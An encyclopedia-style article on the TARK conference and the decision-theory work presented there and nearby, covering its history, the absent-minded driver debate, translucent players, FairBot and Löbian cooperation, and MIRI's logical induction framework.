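# TARK, the conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, as a venue for decision theory

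## What TARK is and how it has run since 1986

TARK, the conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, brings together computer scientists, economists, logicians and philosophers who use mathematics to study what agents know and how they ought to choose. An agent may be a person, a player in a game, or a computer on a network that has to work out what the other computers have heard. The conference has met twenty times since 1986, normally every second year. It is small, and received 65 submissions for its latest meeting, in Düsseldorf in July 2025. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, has been on the programme since at least the early 1990s, alongside a larger body of work on logic and games.

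### Founding, name and meetings

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who taught at Cornell University from 1996, started the series and edited its first volume. Verbrugge (2023), in *Proceedings Nineteenth conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge*, credited the conference to Halpern's initiative. An earlier programme chair, Ramanujam (2016), in *Proceedings Fifteenth Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge*, also named the logician Rohit Parikh as one of the founders. Parikh edited the 1990 volume, and his encouragement brought Ramanujam into the community at the first meeting.

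Halpern once told economists at Princeton that he had a doctorate in mathematics, considered himself a computer scientist, and was there to talk about a subject that mainly philosophers study, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Renaissance Man* (2026). TARK also brings together mathematics, computer science, philosophy and economics.

Until 1994 the "R" in TARK stood for "Reasoning about". The call for the sixth meeting, which Punt (1995) circulated in July 1995 as *Sixth conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge*, has the new name followed by the old one in brackets. The 1996 volume is the first with "Rationality and Knowledge" on the cover, according to the list of meetings in *Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK)* on dblp, a computer science bibliography. The programme had already moved towards decision theory and game theory by then. The 1992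 contents, listed on the bibliographic site researchr, include the game theorist Robert Aumann's "Perspectives on Bounded Rationality" and a paper on decision theory with higher-order beliefs. The 1994 contents, also on researchr, include Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler on case-based decision theory and Ken Binmore on rationality in the centipede game.

The 1998 meeting, at Northwestern University, held a debate on that game. Two players take turns, and each can either pass the move on or end the game. The standard solution works backward from the end. The last player does better by stopping, so the player before should stop first, and so on back to the opening move, where player 1 stops immediately. But to justify that opening move, player 1 has to consider what player 2 would do after already passing once, which the theory counts as irrational. This raises the question of why player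 1 should still assume that player 2 is rational. Someone in the audience replied that mathematicians do the same when they suppose the square root of two to be rational in order to reach a contradiction. The answer was that the square root of two does not choose to be irrational. A reader later asked how the debate ended and was told that such debates never do. Both the story and that exchange appear on a memorial post, Computational Complexity's *Joe Halpern (1953-2026)* (2026).

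The first five meetings were on the Monterey peninsula in California. The sixth was at a seaside resort in the Netherlands, where one of the subjects was the absent-minded driver, a puzzle about an agent who forgets. A three-year gap between 1998 and 2001 moved the series from even to odd years. Meetings since then have been in Siena, Bloomington, Singapore, Brussels, Stanford, Groningen and Chennai, and then in the six places in the table below. The organisers planned to hold the 2021 meeting in Beijing but ran it entirely online because of COVID-19, according to the preface to *Proceedings Eighteenth Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge* (2021).

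Halpern was still general chair in 2025. He died on 13 February 2026, aged 72. The economist Schipper (2026), in *Special Issue in Memory of Joseph Y. Halpern*, called him the "spiritus rector" behind the conferences and invited papers for a memorial issue of the journal *Games and Economic Behavior*, due by the first anniversary of his death. On the usual schedule, the twenty-first meeting would be in 2027. No widely noticed announcement of it had appeared by early December 2026, but that may mean little, because the submission deadline for the July 2025 meeting was in late March of that year.

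### How papers get in, and where they appear

For the 2025 meeting, TARK's organisers asked for extended abstracts of at most ten pages, not counting references, with an optional appendix for proofs. They strongly preferred topics that would interest people outside the author's own discipline. Authors could leave their names on the paper. According to Bjorndahl (2025), in *Proceedings Twentieth Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge*, each of the 65 submissions got three independent reviews, and the committee accepted 33, 22 as talks and 11 as posters with a short "flash talk". Bjorndahl, who chaired the committee, is a former student of Halpern's and has had a paper at every meeting since 2011. Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a community this size, and he passed the submissions where he had one to Verbrugge.

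The table gives figures for the six meetings whose proceedings are in Electronic Proceedings in Theoretical Computer Science (EPTCS), an open-access series. The figures come from the prefaces, including Lang's (2017) preface to *Proceedings Sixteenth Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge* and the preface to *Proceedings Seventeenth Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge* (2019). The 2021 preface has no submission figures, and the 2019 figure is for submitted abstracts.

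| Meeting | EPTCS volume | Submissions | Talks | Posters | Entries in the volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh 2015 | 215 | 63 | 18 | 9 | 21 |
| Liverpool 2017 | 251 | 91 | 18 | 19 | 38 |
| Toulouse 2019 | 297 | 53 | 17 | 8 | 22 |
| Beijing 2021 (online) | 335 | – | – | – | 29 |
| Oxford 2023 | 379 | 82 | 21 | 19 | 40 |
| Düsseldorf 2025 | 437 | 65 | 22 | 11 | 33 |

The committees accepted between 41% (2017) and 51% (2025) of submissions, while the large machine-learning conferences accept about a quarter. Acceptance at TARK is therefore evidence that specialists, often from more than one field, judged a paper competent and interesting, but little evidence of how it would have fared against more competition. Fewer papers get talks. In 2017, a record year, one submission in five got one, and Lang admitted that the committee had turned away papers it could otherwise have accepted.

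TARK's first EPTCS volume was a second edition of the 2015 proceedings. The organisers had put the original on the conference's own web page, where dblp and similar services could not index it, and Ramanujam then arranged the EPTCS edition, which appeared in 2016. It contains only 18 of the 27 contributed papers listed in the original, Ramanujam (2015), *Proceedings of the 15th Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge*. Several of the missing nine are about choice, including Russell Golman and George Loewenstein's paper on preferences about uncertainty, so the EPTCS volume makes the meeting look a little more like a logic conference than it was. Later volumes are also incomplete, though less so, because economists may ask for only a short abstract in the proceedings, with a link to the full working paper.

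### Knowledge as what an agent can rule out

Most TARK papers use one model of knowledge or a variation of it. The modeller lists the possible states of the world and, for each agent, groups them into cells of states that the agent cannot tell apart. An agent knows a proposition if it is true in every state of the cell that contains the actual state.

Suppose a die shows four. Ann learns only whether the number is even, so her cell is {2, 4, 6} and she knows that the number is not one. Bob learns only whether the number is above three, so his cell is {4, 5, 6} and he also knows that it is not one. But Ann does not know that Bob knows this, because as far as she can tell the number could be two, and then Bob's cell would be {1, 2, 3}. Economists and computer scientists care about the difference between everyone knowing something and everyone knowing that everyone knows it, which agreements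 and coordinated action often depend on. A proposition is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

In this model, agents know everything that follows logically from what they know, a side effect that the model's users call logical omniscience. Suppose Ann knows E, and F follows logically from E. Then F is true in every state where E is true, which includes every state in Ann's cell, so Ann knows F. This holds however long the proof from E to F is. A theorem of mathematics is true in every state, so every agent knows every theorem, and anyone who knows the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win.

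This assumption does little harm for a network of computers, because engineers use "knowledge" to mean the information that has reached a machine, whether or not the machine works anything out from it. The assumption is false for an agent that has to do its own thinking. People at TARK have worried about this from the start. The 1986 titles listed on the index site rankdblp include Moshe Vardi's "On Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience", and Barton Lipman presented an axiomatic treatment in 1994.

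### Choice, and the prediction of choice

The standard theory of choice adds numbers to the states. The agent gives each state s a probability P(s) and each outcome a utility, a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ P(s) · u(a, s),

with the sum running over all the states, and a rational agent picks an act for which it is highest. Take a choice between 4 units for certain and a ticket that pays 10 if a fair coin lands heads. The ticket is worth 5, so the agent takes it.

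The ticket could instead pay 10 if a particular two-hundred-digit number is prime. That number is prime in every state or in none, so its probability of being prime is 1 or 0, and the ticket is worth 10 or nothing. Even an agent without time to test the number can't price the ticket at 5 within the theory, because the probabilities again assume logical omniscience.

Games raise a different difficulty, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3.

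The reasoning assumes that the other player's choice stays fixed when I change mine. Suppose instead that the two choices are correlated, as they might be between two copies of one computer program. If the other player cooperates with probability 0.9 when I cooperate and 0.1 when I defect, my expected payoff is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 from cooperating and 5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.4 from defecting. The main dispute in the branch of decision theory that concerns agent foundations is whether a rational agent may use this correlation to calculate expected payoffs.

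Newcomb's problem isolates that dispute. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted the agent would take both.

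With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, those who take one box get $990,000 on average and those who take both get $11,000. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what one should expect on learning that one has done it, so it recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes, so it recommends taking both, because the second box adds $1,000 whether or not the money is already in the other one. The theories disagree whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, since taking one box then has the higher expected payoff on the evidential calculation.

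### Agent foundations and the six volumes

Predictors of this kind are mostly a philosopher's device when the agent is human, but they are easy to build for software, because anyone who has a program's code can run it and see what it does. This is one reason decision theory attracted people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence. Agent foundations is their name for mathematical research on how agents reason and choose when they are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot be logically omniscient. Others can copy or predict it, so its choices may be linked with theirs.

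The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is the organisation most closely associated with this research. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI hoped that a clear theory of rational agency would let people predict what a very capable AI system would do and build one they could trust. Since 2024 it has put policy and public communication ahead of technical work.

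Only two of the 183 entries in TARK's six EPTCS volumes have authors from MIRI. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published a paper on uncertainty about mathematics in 2017, and Abram Demski wrote one on bounded rationality with Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer in 2023. Oesterheld and Conitzer returned in 2025 without a MIRI co-author. The contents lists don't give affiliations, so the MIRI count depends on recognising names and could miss an occasional collaborator. The total of 183 includes the three invited papers of 2015 and the papers that appear only as abstracts. Counts based on dblp are nearer 165 because it leaves out abstract-only papers; its listing for *18th TARK 2021* has 19 of that year's 29 entries.

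Much of the rest is logic. About half of the 33 papers from 2025 are on logics of knowledge, belief and related notions, including the muddy-children puzzle, a standard example in the field for decades. Game theory is the next most common topic, followed by voting, auctions, belief revision and distributed computing. Papers on individual choice appear only a few at a time. The 2017 volume had one by Philippe Mongin on Bayesian decision theory, and the 2025 volume had one on Choquet expected utility, a variant of expected utility in which the weights on the states need not behave like probabilities. The 2023 volume had more of them than most, including Harvey Lederman's on incomplete preferences and Saira Khan's on Death in Damascus, a relative of Newcomb's problem in which any choice the agent settles on is evidence that the other would have been better.

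No title in the six volumes refers to Löb's theorem, the result in logic behind Löbian cooperation, in which programs cooperate when they find proofs about each other. The closest paper in the series may be Raymond Smullyan's "Logicians Who Reason About Themselves", from the first meeting in 1986. It turns the theorems of Gödel and Löb into puzzles about what a reasoner can believe about its own beliefs, but includes no games.

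## Forgetful agents and players who can be seen through, 1996 to 2015

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor links an agent's choice to someone else's. TARK papers of this period described similar links without a predictor. The absent-minded driver faces the same choice twice and cannot tell the two occasions apart, so he will presumably decide the same way both times. A translucent player thinks her opponent may notice and respond if she changes her mind.

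### The driver's plan, and his second thoughts

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, described a man in a bar planning his drive home. The highway has two exits that look alike. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. He knows in advance that when he reaches an exit, he will not be able to tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

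If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by tossing a coin. Suppose he continues with probability p at each intersection. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the value of the plan is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Now he is on the road and sees an intersection. A driver who follows the plan reaches the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first, so he should believe with probability 3/5 that this is the first. Piccione and Rubinstein held that belief fixed and asked which p would be best from here on. At the first intersection the whole plan is still ahead of him, worth 4p − 3p². At the second he gets 4 by exiting and 1 by continuing, which comes to 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is therefore

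3/5 · (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 · (4 − 3p).

The best p is now 1/3. By switching from 2/3 to 1/3 he seems to raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at both intersections would average only V(1/3) = 1. He has also learned nothing that would justify the switch, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection, and his preferences haven't changed.

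The conflict is even starker without the coin. The best plan is then to continue at both intersections, for a payoff of 1. But when a driver following that plan reaches an intersection, he thinks it is equally likely to be either one, so exiting appears to have an expected payoff of 2.

### The reply at TARK 1996

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry denied that there was any paradox. They had presented the first version at TARK in 1996, when Piccione and Rubinstein's paper was already circulating. They argued that a driver at one intersection decides only what to do there, and should take his behaviour at the other as given because he isn't there to control it.

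Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, and so believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first. His two options are worth:

- **Exit:** 3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 1.6.
- **Continue:** 3/5 · (2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 4) + 2/5 · 1 = 3/5 · 2 + 2/5 = 1.6.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. If he had planned to continue with probability 1/3, he would believe with probability 3/4 that he was at the first intersection. Continuing would then be worth 2.5 and exiting 1, so he would have reason to depart from that plan.

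The agreement at 2/3 follows from the algebra. For any p, continuing beats exiting by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), and 4 − 6p is the slope of V(p), so the driver is indifferent exactly where the plan's value peaks. Piccione and Rubinstein had themselves proved that, in general, the best plan always passes this test, and they credited discussions with Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson. The two sides agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether this was the only reasonable test.

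Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) replied to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reporting that several other authors had also arrived at 2/3, each from a different assumption. Itzhak Gilboa treated the driver as two agents, with chance deciding which of them acts first. Halpern let the driver reconsider only at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein were not surprised that a paradox disappears once someone adds a suitable assumption. They also pointed out that Gilboa's game has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, with an average payoff of 2, more than any single driver can get.

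They objected to Aumann and his co-authors, asking why the driver should regard a change of mind as a single event when he knows that he will face identical circumstances again. The question is fair, because two runs of the same reasoning on the same evidence should normally give the same result, and holding one fixed while varying the other assumes that they could differ. A causal decision theorist does the same in Newcomb's problem by holding the content of the box fixed while varying the choice.

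### What the driver should believe

The trouble arises partly because the driver's probabilities change although he gets no news. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, isolated this effect with a passenger who controls nothing, in a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections. The passenger gives probability 1/4 to reaching the end of the road when he is at the start, and 1/3 when he is at an intersection. A ticket that costs $30 and pays $100 at the end of the road is therefore a bad buy at the start and a good one at an intersection. Both judgments are correct, because a passenger who buys at every intersection holds two tickets whenever he reaches the end, which gives him an average profit of $5.

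The same double counting leads to another answer to the driver's problem. If the driver's belief about where he is varies with p instead of staying at 3/5, his expected payoff at an intersection is (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at p ≈ 0.53. *Rational updating at the crossroads* (Milano and Perea, 2023) defended this as the right choice on the road. It argued that the driver learns at an intersection that he has not already taken the first exit, and that a driver who updates in any other way will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. The bets support the paper's rule for updating beliefs, but they give less support to 0.53 as a choice, because the driver collects his payoff once per trip, however many intersections he passes, and he averages 1.28 per trip with 0.53, compared with 1.33 with 2/3.

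Another way to resolve the paradox is to change the beliefs. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argued that the paradox arises only for "thirders", who count each intersection separately, as the calculations above do. The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, another puzzle about forgetting. "Halfers" divide the probability of each route among the intersections on it. A halfer's expected payoff at an intersection is 4p − 3p² again, so the best p is still 2/3. But halfers accept some bets that lose money on average. Piccione and Rubinstein described a case with two equally likely routes, one with one stop and the other with two. At every stop, a halfer will accept a bet that wins $1.10 on the short route and loses $1 on the long one, for an average loss of 45 cents per trip.

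The table compares the answers by what the driver's choice can affect under each one. The last column gives the average payoff of a driver who uses that p at both intersections.

| What varies with the driver's choice | p | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both intersections, seen from the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Only the present action, the other held at 2/3 (Aumann and colleagues) | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Present and later actions, belief held at 3/5 (Piccione and Rubinstein) | 1/3 | 1.00 |
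| The same, but with a belief that fits the p chosen (Piccione and Rubinstein) | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Both actions and the belief (Milano and Perea) | 0.53 | 1.28 |

### What Wei Dai took from the TARK paper

The absent-minded driver problem reached agent foundations through LessWrong, the discussion site where much of that research first appeared. Wei Dai (2009), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, used the version by Aumann, Hart and Perry because it was shorter and more straightforward than the original. He also took from them the distinction between a planning-optimal choice, which is best when the driver plans at the bar, and an action-optimal choice, which passes their test on the road.

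Dai disputed the need for the second standard, arguing that the driver could remember the best plan, or work it out again at each intersection, and carry it out. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai had proposed, generalizes this approach. The agent chooses the policy that looks best before it observes anything, then follows that policy whatever it observes.

He listed several defects of action-optimality. If the driver has no coin, no choice is action-optimal. A driver who expects to continue prefers to exit, as shown above, and one who expects to exit must be at the first intersection, where continuing would get him home. There can also be too many action-optimal choices. If the three payoffs are changed to 1, 0 and 3, always continuing is best, with a payoff of 3. But a driver who expects to exit everywhere will still exit, because continuing once would take him to the second exit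 and a payoff of 0.

Aumann and colleagues did not offer action-optimality as a complete guide to choice, the role in which these defects would matter. They held that the driver has to coordinate his actions at the planning stage, and asked whether the plan would still make sense to him later. Their disagreement with UDT is over a driver who arrives at an intersection without a plan. They thought he would have some hard thinking to do, whereas under UDT he should make the plan then. Dai admitted in the comments that UDT gets this answer without using the probability of being at the first intersection, and he found that unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

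LessWrong's reference page on the *absent minded driver dilemma* describes it as a Newcomb-like problem in which imperfect memory alone links the two decisions, without a predictor. Economists and computer scientists have since adopted the same vocabulary. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined separate causal and evidential equilibria for forgetful players and studied how hard each is to compute. A 2023 TARK paper also studied imperfect recall.

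### Translucent players

In ordinary game theory, a player who considers changing her strategy assumes that the other players will keep theirs. Halpern and Rafael Pass dropped this assumption at TARK 2013, in Chennai. In their model players are translucent, meaning that a player may believe that if she changed her strategy, the others might notice and change theirs.

They asked which strategies remain possible when every player is rational in this sense and believes that the others would still be rational even if she switched strategies. They found that a strategy is ruled out only if its best payoff is lower than the worst payoff of another strategy, and the test then repeats on the strategies that are left. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the best payoff from cooperating is 3 and the worst from defecting is 1, so cooperation survives.

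Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, a paper from TARK 2015, turned this into an explanation of how people behave in experiments. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. A player who intends to cooperate has two beliefs:

- the other player will cooperate with probability β;
- if she herself switches to defecting, the other will detect it with probability α and then defect too.

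If she cooperates, she expects βb − c. If she defects, the other cooperates only when he was going to and has not detected the switch, so she expects (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is better when

αβb > c.

If b = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.8, then with α = 0.5 the left side is 1.2, and she cooperates because she expects 1.4 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. With α = 0.4 the left side is 0.96, and she defects because she expects 1.44 from defecting and still 1.4 from cooperating. If b rises to 10, a detection chance of 0.13 is enough for her to cooperate. With α = 0 the condition always fails, as in the standard argument for defecting.

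A causal decision theorist can accept all this, because the player believes that her switch would cause the other player's. But the probabilities can be the same as for correlated choices. If β = 0.9 and α = 8/9, the other player cooperates with probability 0.9 when she does and 0.1 when she doesn't, as in the first section's example of two similar programs.

Capraro and Halpern derived conditions for three other games as well. Assuming that a fair number of people hold each combination of α and β, the model recovers six patterns from earlier experiments:

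- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperate more when the benefit is larger and less when the cost is larger.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two people name a sum and the one who names less gets a bonus at the other's expense. They cooperate less, by naming the maximum less often, as the bonus grows.
- In the Public Goods game, players pay into a pool that grows and is then split equally. They contribute more when the return is higher.
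- They also contribute more when the group is larger.
- In Bertrand competition, the firm with the lowest price makes all the sales. Firms cooperate on a high price less often when there are more of them.
- They also do so less often when the minimum price is higher.

The model produces a group-size effect in the Public Goods game because, in a larger group, more people might notice a defection and stop contributing. If each dollar in the pool returns ρ to each of N players, contributing is rational when αβρ(N − 1) > 1 − ρ. With α = 0.3, β = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, that requires at least seven players.

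Most of the experiments were anonymous and ran over computers, so nobody could have detected anything. Capraro and Halpern answered that people bring to the laboratory beliefs that serve them in everyday life. They cited evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can see through them, and an experiment in which 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63% when they did not. The model predicts a difference in this direction, since detection cannot change the choice of an opponent who has already moved.

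The evidence for the model is still indirect. Nobody had measured α, and the six patterns were already known when the model was proposed. Capraro and Halpern found that a rival theory, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, also fits all six. They did not claim translucency was the only correct explanation.

### Programs that read each other

Translucency depends on a player's beliefs about detection, which may be false. Detection can have a firmer basis when the players are computer programs, because one program can read another's source code.

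In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player would gain by submitting a different one. His solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. In any game, the same method can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold her down to.

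The weakness of these programs is that they compare texts. Critch (2016) pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that one irrelevant change, such as an added comment, makes two such programs defect against each other. Independent programmers would hardly ever write identical files.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison with a search for a proof, an idea that came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Without the theorem, one might expect both to find no proof and defect, since each one's choice seems to depend on the other's.

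Let T be a formal system that can prove basic facts about numbers and programs, and write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem states:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

In other words, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. The proof uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Suppose that T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, and from these two facts it proves P. By the theorem's assumption, P is then true. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T proves L, then P", which is equivalent to L. T therefore proves L, and also proves that it proves L, so it proves P.

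For two FairBots, let A mean that the first cooperates and B mean that the second cooperates. The two programs' texts may differ, as long as both follow the FairBot rule.

1. From the source code, T can prove that A holds exactly when □B does, and that B holds exactly when □A does.
2. If T proves "A and B", then it proves A and it proves B, so □A and □B both hold.
3. By step 1, □B makes A true and □A makes B true. So T can prove □(A and B) → (A and B).
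4. By Löb's theorem, T proves "A and B".
5. The proofs that the two programs are looking for therefore exist. Each program finds one, and both cooperate.

FairBot is also safe against a program that defects. If T proves only true statements, it can't prove that a defector cooperates, so FairBot defects too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) combines these two points to show that a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium. FairBot's rule doesn't depend on the payoffs, whereas a translucent player stops cooperating once the cost rises above αβb. However, FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have gotten 5 by defecting.

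As described, FairBot would never finish when no proof exists, because there is always another candidate to check. Critch's version checks only proofs up to a length limit k and defects if it finds none. Löb's theorem does not cover this case, because the argument above relies on reasoning in T about T's own proofs, which adds length, so the proof each program needs might be longer than the limit. Critch proved a bounded form of the theorem, in which the assumption concerns only proofs within a limit that grows fast enough with k, and the conclusion holds for every sufficiently large k. Two bounded FairBots with large enough limits therefore cooperate, and both finish.

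Neither paper was published at TARK, and no title in TARK's EPTCS volumes is about Löb's theorem. According to the bibliography of *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), a version of the 2014 paper appeared at a workshop on multi-agent interaction at AAAI-14, a large artificial-intelligence conference, and Critch's theorem appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019 under a different title.

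Löb's theorem can also work against cooperation. If two programs each cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect, they end up defecting against each other, even though this rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The proof uses the same five steps, with A and B now meaning that the two programs defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, collected surprises of this kind and listed ten open problems. They concluded that game theory was poorly equipped for players who can read each other's code, since even the outcome of a single game can be hard to foresee.

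## MIRI's paper on uncertainty about mathematics, 2017

FairBot cooperates only when it finds a proof, but an agent often has to choose before it can find one. It then needs probabilities for statements that it could settle by calculation if it had the time. At TARK 2017, in Liverpool, five MIRI researchers proposed a standard for such probabilities in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017). They treated an agent's probabilities as market prices and required that no efficient trading strategy could make unlimited money from them.

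### A digit of π and 1 + 1 = 2

Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A perfect Bayesian, whose beliefs always obey those laws, must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation. This is again the problem of logical omniscience, which the statistician I. J. Good had recognized by 1950.

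Yet 10% seems the sensible answer for anyone who hasn't computed the digit. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, made the same point with the 10^100th digit, for which most people would give each possible value a probability of about 10%. This differs from uncertainty about how a coin landed, because a digit of π can be worked out by thinking alone.

Earlier writers, including the philosopher Ian Hacking in 1967, had suggested suspending the rule about A and B until the agent has proved that A implies B. That permits a probability of 10% for φ, but also 90%. According to MIRI's 2016 announcement, *New paper*, Garrabrant arrived at a more informative standard while trying to combine the ability to recognize patterns in what is provable with the ability to recognize statistical patterns, such as the apparent randomness of π's digits. MIRI had simple algorithms for each,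 but they seemed incompatible.

### From prices to logical inductors

The definition starts with a pricing, a computable function that gives every sentence of a formal language a rational number between 0 and 1. The number is the price in dollars of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false. A reasoner who prices φ at 0.10 must be willing to both buy and sell shares in φ at 10 cents. A market is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day, representing the reasoner's changing beliefs.

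Proofs come from a deductive process, which adds a finite number of sentences each day to a list of established ones and never removes any. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. The reasoner tries to get the prices right before the proofs arrive.

A trader is a rule that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day's. These amounts must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

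Most of a trader's shares will not have paid out yet, so their value is uncertain. The definition therefore covers every "world" that is still plausible on a given day, which is any way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the sentences established so far. A trader exploits the market if the net value of its holdings, across all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

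Suppose φ is true, a proof of it appears on day 10, and its market price stays at 50 cents forever. One trader buys a share every day.

| Day | Shares held | Total paid | Lowest plausible net value | Highest plausible net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | –$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | –$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 100 | 100 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |

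The trader never risks more than $4.50 and its profit grows without limit, so it exploits the market. If the price had risen to $1 on day 11, the profit would have stopped at $5, and this trader would not have exploited the market, because the criterion allows any finite amount of error.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the longer preprint behind the TARK paper, gives the example of two sentences that are each unprovable, although it is a theorem that at least one is true. A trader buys ten shares of each, at 20 and 30 cents a share, for a total of $5. Once the theorem is proved, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

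### A weaker Dutch book test, and a market that passes it

A Dutch book is a set of bets that is sure to lose money for whoever accepts it. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by arguing that anyone whose probabilities break them will consider each bet in some Dutch book fair. But the philosopher Ellery Eells noted that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against someone just by knowing one logical fact that the other person doesn't. For example, someone who prices a true mathematical statement φ at 10 cents will sell shares at that price that are certain to pay $1. To be safe from every bookmaker, a reasoner would have to be logically omniscient.

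Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the test by considering only bookmakers who can work out their bets efficiently, and by allowing those bookmakers to win a limited amount. This let them prove that for any deductive process there is a computable market that satisfies the criterion. The preprint constructs such a market.

1. List all the efficiently computable traders. No program can tell in general which other programs are efficient, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial time limit and cuts the program off when it reaches the limit.
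2. Combine the traders into one firm. Each trader appears with a budget of $1, again with $2, and so on, and the weights shrink fast enough that the firm can lose at most $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, so could the firm, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited.
3. On day n, choose prices at which the firm's trades that day can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. To see that such prices exist, imagine raising the price of whatever the firm wants to buy and lowering the price of whatever it wants to sell. Because the firm's orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which this adjustment stops. There the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit. A computer can find prices close enough to these by trying rational numbers one after another.
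4. The firm's total profit then stays below $1, so it doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

The market needs far more computing time than any single trader because it must simulate a growing number of them. A logical inductor is therefore a limited reasoner, but it has more resources than the traders it is tested against.

### What the prices learn

Most proofs about logical inductors have the same form. They show that if the prices lacked some good property, an efficient trader could exploit the flaw, and by definition no such trader exists.

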